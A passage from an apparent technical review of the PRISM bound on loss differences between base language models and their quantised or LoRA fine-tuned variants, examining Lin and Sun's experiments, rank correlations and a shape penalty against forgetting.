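with every quantity after L_T′, apart from B and κ, measured on the old data. In the running example, the feature term is 0.46 and the head term 0.44. If B = 5, κ = 4 and the base model's target risk is 0.50, the bound is 0.50 + 1.04 + 0.88 = 2.42. Guessing evenly among three tokens has a risk of log 3 ≈ 1.10, so the result is vacuous, although without the shift the same terms would have added only 0.90.

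Someone with unlabelled target inputs can run both models on them and compute both terms directly, without B or κ. These factors are useful only when there are no target inputs yet, and then they have to come from an assumption about how different the target can be.

The shift may also change the rule that links inputs to labels, which is called conditional shift. Neither term involves labels, so the limit on the difference between the two models holds under any such shift. The whole effect of the shift in this rule is in L_T′, the base model's risk on the target, which the PRISM bound does not limit. Estimating that risk requires labelled target data or one of the assumptions that the earlier bounds need, such as a small joint error λ.

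Under covariate shift, the base model's risk satisfies L_T′ ≤ B · L_T because cross-entropy is never negative. The variant's risk satisfies L_P′ ≤ B · L_P for the same reason, which requires no comparison of features or heads. Going through the base model gives a tighter bound only if the PRISM bound on the measured data is less than √B times the actual difference L_P − L_T. On real models, the PRISM bound is usually more than a hundred times that difference, so B would have to exceed about 10,000. The combined bound is more useful when a developer has already tested the base model on labelled target data and wants to bound a variant's risk without testing it there.

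A variant can also match its base model perfectly and still perform badly on the target data. An exact copy of the classifier in Zhao and colleagues' one-dimensional example has feature and head terms of 0 on any data, but it is wrong on every target input.

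## The PRISM experiments: quantised and fine-tuned language models

Lin and Sun tested the bound on seven open language models with about 8 billion parameters each. Three are the base versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Ministral 3, and three are the instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The seventh is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1 model. The main results come from the base versions of Llama and Qwen.

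A model of this size takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and quantising it to 4 bits reduces this to 4 gigabytes. Lin and Sun used three kinds of quantisation:

- GGUF, a file format whose compressed versions round the weights to between 8 and 2 bits
- GPTQ, which uses sample text to keep each layer's output close to the original, mostly at 4 bits
- BitsAndBytes, which compresses the original file as it loads, with one 8-bit and two 4-bit number formats (NF4 and FP4).

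Only GGUF also compresses the output layer, so with W = I the head term is 0 for the other two.

Lin and Sun also fine-tuned Llama and Qwen with LoRA and a frozen output layer, so the head term is again 0. The training tasks were TruthfulQA, questions that many people answer with a misconception, and BBQ, which tests for social bias. They saved a checkpoint every 25 steps up to step 300. The change in loss on other benchmarks measures how much the model forgot.

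Those benchmarks are MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), ARC (multiple-choice questions on school science), TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (questions about a given passage) and GSM8K (school mathematics with worked solutions). Each model receives the question and the reference answer as input, and its risk is the average cross-entropy on the answer's tokens. The quantisation tests used 512 examples from each benchmark, and the fine-tuning tests used 256.

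### A bound of 268 for a gap of 0.37

In one of the PRISM experiments, Lin and Sun compressed Llama-3.1-8B to 2 bits with GGUF and ran the original and compressed models on MMLU. The root mean square length of the features was 138.95 in the original and 143.86 in the compressed model, and the similarity Ω between the two models' features was 0.7751.

1. The scale part is (143.86 − 138.95)² ≈ 24.
2. The shape part is 2 × 138.95 × 143.86 × (1 − 0.7751) ≈ 8,990.
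3. The root mean square distance between the features is √(24 + 8,990) ≈ 95.
4. K_feat is 2.61 for Llama, so the feature term is 2.61 × 95 ≈ 248.
5. The head term is 19.6, and the bound is 267.7.

The measured difference in risk was 0.366. A model that gave all 128,256 tokens the same probability would have a loss of log 128,256 ≈ 11.8. The bound allows the compressed model's loss to be more than twenty times that, so it is numerically vacuous.

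The ratio of bound to gap is even larger for variants that barely changed. Converting Llama's weights from one 16-bit format to another gave a bound of 6.1 on ARC when the gap was 0.003. The 8-bit GGUF version had a bound of 19.2 and a gap of 0.0005.

Lin and Sun attribute much of the looseness to the Lipschitz step, which applies the worst-case slope even to tokens that the model predicts with confidence. In the row above, even if the features caused the whole gap of 0.366, the average loss rose by only 0.004 per unit of distance, while K_feat allows 2.61. In *How Stable is the Next Token?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues take a less pessimistic approach to the same geometry. Instead of using one constant for all predictions, they measure how far the model's internal state can move in each case before its leading next-token prediction changes significantly.

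On SQuAD, the NF4 version of Llama had the same average loss as the original to four decimal places, although the root mean square distance between their features was about 32. Increases in loss on some answers almost certainly cancelled out decreases on others.

The bound is not always vacuous. After Llama was fine-tuned on BBQ, its features on GSM8K were almost unchanged, and the bound was 0.69 for a gap of 0.061. Even this bound, one of the tightest, was about eleven times the gap.

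### Where the drift occurs

At low precision the shape part is usually much larger than the scale part (8,990 against 24 in the example). *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) reached a similar result by comparing quantised models with a 16-bit original, layer by layer, using centred kernel alignment (CKA), the measure of feature similarity from the section on stitching. A 4-bit model kept nearly the same structure as an 8-bit one, while a 2-bit model lost it. In Lin and Sun's results for Llama on ARC, Ω likewise falls from 0.98 for the 4-bit GGUF version to 0.74 for the 2-bit one. This agreement supports the shape measurement but does not test the bound.

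The scale part matters in a few cases. For the 2-bit version of Qwen on GSM8K, the typical feature length rose from 273 to 318, and the scale part made up about 18% of the squared distance. Fine-tuning can increase or decrease the scale. On ARC and MMLU, the length of Llama's features grew slightly after fine-tuning on TruthfulQA and shrank after fine-tuning on BBQ.

### Does the ranking survive?

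A bound can be hundreds of times too large and still rank variants correctly. Lin and Sun measure this agreement in order with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, 0 when their orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

For quantised versions of Llama and Qwen, the correlation between the bound and the measured gap averaged 0.875 over ten combinations of model and benchmark, ranging from 0.53 (Qwen on ARC) to 1.00 (Qwen on SQuAD). For the other five models, the correlation averaged about 0.76 over 25 combinations.

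The lowest value was −0.02, for the instruction-tuned Qwen on GSM8K. Lin and Sun argue that the differences between variants there were mostly noise, because the gaps averaged only 0.0036. That is reasonable, but two variants with bounds of 133 and 176 had losses within 0.001 of the original's.

The DeepSeek model on SQuAD is a harder case because its gaps were large enough to rank. The 2-bit version had the largest bound, 233, but a gap of only 0.014, while the 6-bit version had a bound of 59 and a gap of 0.056. The correlation between bound and gap was 0.52.

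The average correlation for LoRA checkpoints of Llama was 0.831. It was 0.958 after training on TruthfulQA, which implies about 0.70 for BBQ. Lin and Sun report the same pattern for Qwen in eight of ten combinations and say the other two had too little forgetting to rank.

The bounds also follow the order of the gaps only within one base model. On MMLU, the 2-bit Ministral had a bound of 119 and a gap of 0.50, while the 2-bit Llama had a bound of 268 and a smaller gap of 0.37. Ministral's token vectors lie closer together, so its K_feat is 0.98 and its bounds are smaller regardless of the damage to the model.

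### Simpler scores rank as well

A high rank correlation is impressive only if easier methods do worse. Sorting the variants by their number of bits is the easiest method and requires no measurement. Leaving out Llama on MMLU, Lin and Sun's published per-variant figures give a mean correlation of 0.85 over the other nine model-benchmark combinations, both for the bound and for sorting by bits. (Their own average for the bound is slightly higher and uses some variants that the tables merge.) For the fine-tuned models, sorting by the number of training steps would probably also do well, because the checkpoints come from one run and forgetting tends to grow during training.

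The bound can help rank variants with the same number of bits by their gap. The same nine combinations contain 39 pairs of 4-bit variants, each pair from one model on one benchmark. The bound was higher for the variant with the larger gap in 26 pairs, compared with about half expected from guessing. The feature term alone ranked 30 pairs correctly.

Two established measures of feature similarity, CKA and SVCCA, also did as well as the bound on the full set of examples. SVCCA keeps the strongest directions of variation in each model and measures how well they correlate. CKA and SVCCA reached a mean correlation of 0.899, compared with 0.875 for the bound. The difference is smaller than the standard error of 0.04 that Lin and Sun give for the bound's average, so it isn't evidence that CKA or SVCCA is better.

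This result is surprising because CKA does not depend on the output layer and ignores both rotations and, as *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) explains, uniform scaling of the features. For these variants, the additional terms in the PRISM bound did little to improve the ranking.

Features can also change, as measured by CKA, while behaviour does not. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes language models trained to have low CKA with one another. The CKA between their features fell, but their outputs and loss gradients stayed very similar. PRISM's feature term can also change while behaviour does not, as the examples in the last section showed. The good rankings reflect how quantisation and fine-tuning usually change a network, so a variant produced in another way might not follow the pattern.

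### What the head term adds

The full bound adds a head term to the feature term, which can make the ranking worse. In an earlier version of the paper, with W = I, the mean correlation fell from 0.868 for the feature term alone to 0.820 for the full bound. With the rotation that best aligns the features, adding the head term raised the correlation from 0.873 to 0.912.

With the identity alignment, GGUF variants have a head term and the others do not, which can make the bound rank variants incorrectly. On ARC, the 6-bit GGUF version of Qwen had a bound of 115, mostly from its head term, and a gap of 0.005. The NF4 version had no head term, a bound of 98 and a gap of 0.133. The bound therefore ranked the two in the wrong order, whereas their feature terms, 29 and 98, ranked them correctly. On SQuAD the head term helped, and the full bound ranked all the Qwen variants correctly.

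| Qwen3-8B-Base on SQuAD | Feature term | Head term | Bound | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 8 bits | 12.5 | 24.5 | 37.0 | 0.005 |
| GGUF, 6 bits | 26.8 | 77.4 | 104.3 | 0.021 |
| GGUF, 4 bits | 66.7 | 77.8 | 144.5 | 0.117 |
| GGUF, 2 bits | 236.3 | 79.7 | 316.1 | 0.857 |
| BitsAndBytes, 8 bits | 42.1 | 0 | 42.1 | 0.012 |
| BitsAndBytes, NF4 | 99.3 | 0 | 99.3 | 0.017 |

Lin and Sun use the 6-bit row to show how to diagnose a compressed model. The features hardly changed, and the head term accounts for 77.4 of the 104.3 total, so the compressed output layer is the likely source of the change. They suggest keeping that layer at full precision. A single similarity score between features could not locate the change.

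However, the head term's large share of the bound does not mean that it causes a large share of the gap. The whole gap in that row is 0.021, so a repair could recover little. The head term is also nearly constant from 6 bits down to 2, while the gap grows fortyfold. The term is large mainly because it sums over the whole vocabulary. Dividing 77.4 by √2 gives a root mean square change of about 55 in the logit vector, or about 0.14 per logit across Qwen's 151,936 tokens. If every logit moved by exactly 0.14, up or down, the loss could change by at most 0.28. The term correctly identifies which part of the model changed, but a developer who knows how the file was made already knows this.

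### The gap comes free with the same pass

The experiments score each model on reference answers, so the run that produces the features also produces both losses. Subtracting one loss from the other gives the exact gap on those examples. Someone who has the answers therefore doesn't need a bound on the gap or a separate way to rank variants by it.

Lin and Sun's main reply is that the bound needs fewer examples. They compared the ranking from eight sequences with the ranking from the full set. The correlation was 0.932 for the bound and 0.795 for the gap, which needed more than a hundred sequences to become as stable. CKA and SVCCA also became less reliable on small samples. This stability is an advantage when examples are scarce, but a stable ranking can still be wrong. Sorting by number of bits needs no examples. Where reference answers already exist, evaluating a model on a few hundred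 short questions takes little compute.

The bound has a clearer advantage when there are no reference answers, because it needs no labels. In a multiple-choice test, where the answer is a single token, the questions alone are enough to compute it. For longer answers, the later features depend on the text the model reads, so Lin and Sun tested a substitute for the reference answers. Each of 12 compressed versions of Llama wrote up to 128 tokens in reply to 100 mathematics questions, then both that version and the original model scored the text. The bound ranked the resulting gaps with a correlation of 0.947, about the same as on reference answers (0.958). However, the gap on a compressed model's own text measures how far its predictions depart from the original's, not whether its answers are right.

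### Training against the shape term

With a frozen output layer and W = I, the bound consists of the feature term alone, and most of that term is usually shape. Lin and Sun therefore added a penalty to LoRA fine-tuning:

total loss = task loss + λ(1 − Ω),

where Ω compares the current features with the original model's on 32 fixed sequences from the fine-tuning task. The comparison method, replay, adds the ordinary cross-entropy on the same sequences instead. The table gives the average forgetting over the five benchmarks, which is the absolute change in loss after 300 steps. The last column gives the average of 1 − Ω when there was no penalty.

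| Model and fine-tuning task | No penalty | Replay | Shape penalty | Shape drift without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 0.843 | 0.764 | 0.681 | 0.094 |
| Llama, BBQ | 0.179 | 0.241 | 0.195 | 0.068 |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 0.263 | 0.282 | 0.270 | 0.009 |
| Qwen, BBQ | 0.112 | 0.110 | 0.112 | 0.001 |

The penalty helped in one of four cases, Llama with TruthfulQA, where it cut forgetting by 19%, compared with 9% for replay. Over 90% of the improvement came from SQuAD and TriviaQA, where forgetting was greatest, and replay did slightly better on ARC and MMLU. Even with the penalty, the loss on TriviaQA changed by 2.1. Lin and Sun also chose the strength of each method using the same forgetting scores they reported, which biases the results in favour of both methods.

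The result for this case seems stable. Over three random seeds, average forgetting was 0.815 without the penalty and 0.680 with it. L2-SP and EWC, two standard methods that keep the weights near their original values, gave 0.763 and 0.751. With other draws of 8, 16 or 32 reference sequences, forgetting stayed between 0.666 and 0.716.

Freezing 16 of the model's layers reduced forgetting far more, to 0.404. The frozen model also learned the new task better than a model fine-tuned without any penalty, with a loss of 0.924 against 0.950. Lin and Sun discount the result because the shape penalty gave a lower loss on the new task, 0.872, but a developer who cares most about the old abilities might well prefer layer freezing.

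Qwen's features hardly moved during fine-tuning, so the penalty had nothing to correct. The BBQ result for Llama is more informative because the penalty worked as designed, reducing shape drift by 73%, yet average forgetting rose by 9%. Forgetting fell from 0.143 to 0.017 on TriviaQA and from 0.061 to 0.013 on GSM8K, but it rose from 0.078 to 0.154 on ARC and from 0.353 to 0.500 on MMLU. On ARC the bound fell from 174 to 78 while the gap doubled. When a bound is thousands of times larger than the gap, lowering it does not force the gap to shrink.

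Lin and Sun conclude that the penalty is worthwhile when the shape drifts and the forgetting follows that drift. Drift is easy to check before choosing a penalty, but checking whether forgetting follows it means measuring the forgetting, which again requires reference answers.

### One data distribution at a time

In all these experiments, both models read the same text, and the bound and the gap are computed on the same examples. In the fine-tuning tests, Lin and Sun evaluate the model on tasks other than the one it was trained on, but they recompute the bound on each benchmark. They never compute the bound on one distribution and check it on another, as the factors √B and √κ from the last section would allow.

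The published figures suggest that damage measured on one dataset would poorly predict damage on another. After fine-tuning on TruthfulQA, Llama's loss changed by 0.029 on ARC and by 2.583 on TriviaQA, 89 times as much, so a developer who tested only on ARC would have seen almost no damage. The two bounds were 148 and 261, which differ by a factor of less than two.

Rankings transfer better between benchmarks. Ranking the quantised versions of Llama by their bound on ARC predicts the order of their gaps on TriviaQA with a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.96 for the bound measured on TriviaQA itself. But ranking them by number of bits gives 0.91, so the ARC result shows only that heavily compressed models do worse on both benchmarks.

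Only Lin and Sun appear to have tested the bound so far. The most useful independent test would use variants with the same number of bits, measure their features on unlabelled text from one source, and compare the resulting ranking of the variants with their losses on labelled text from another.
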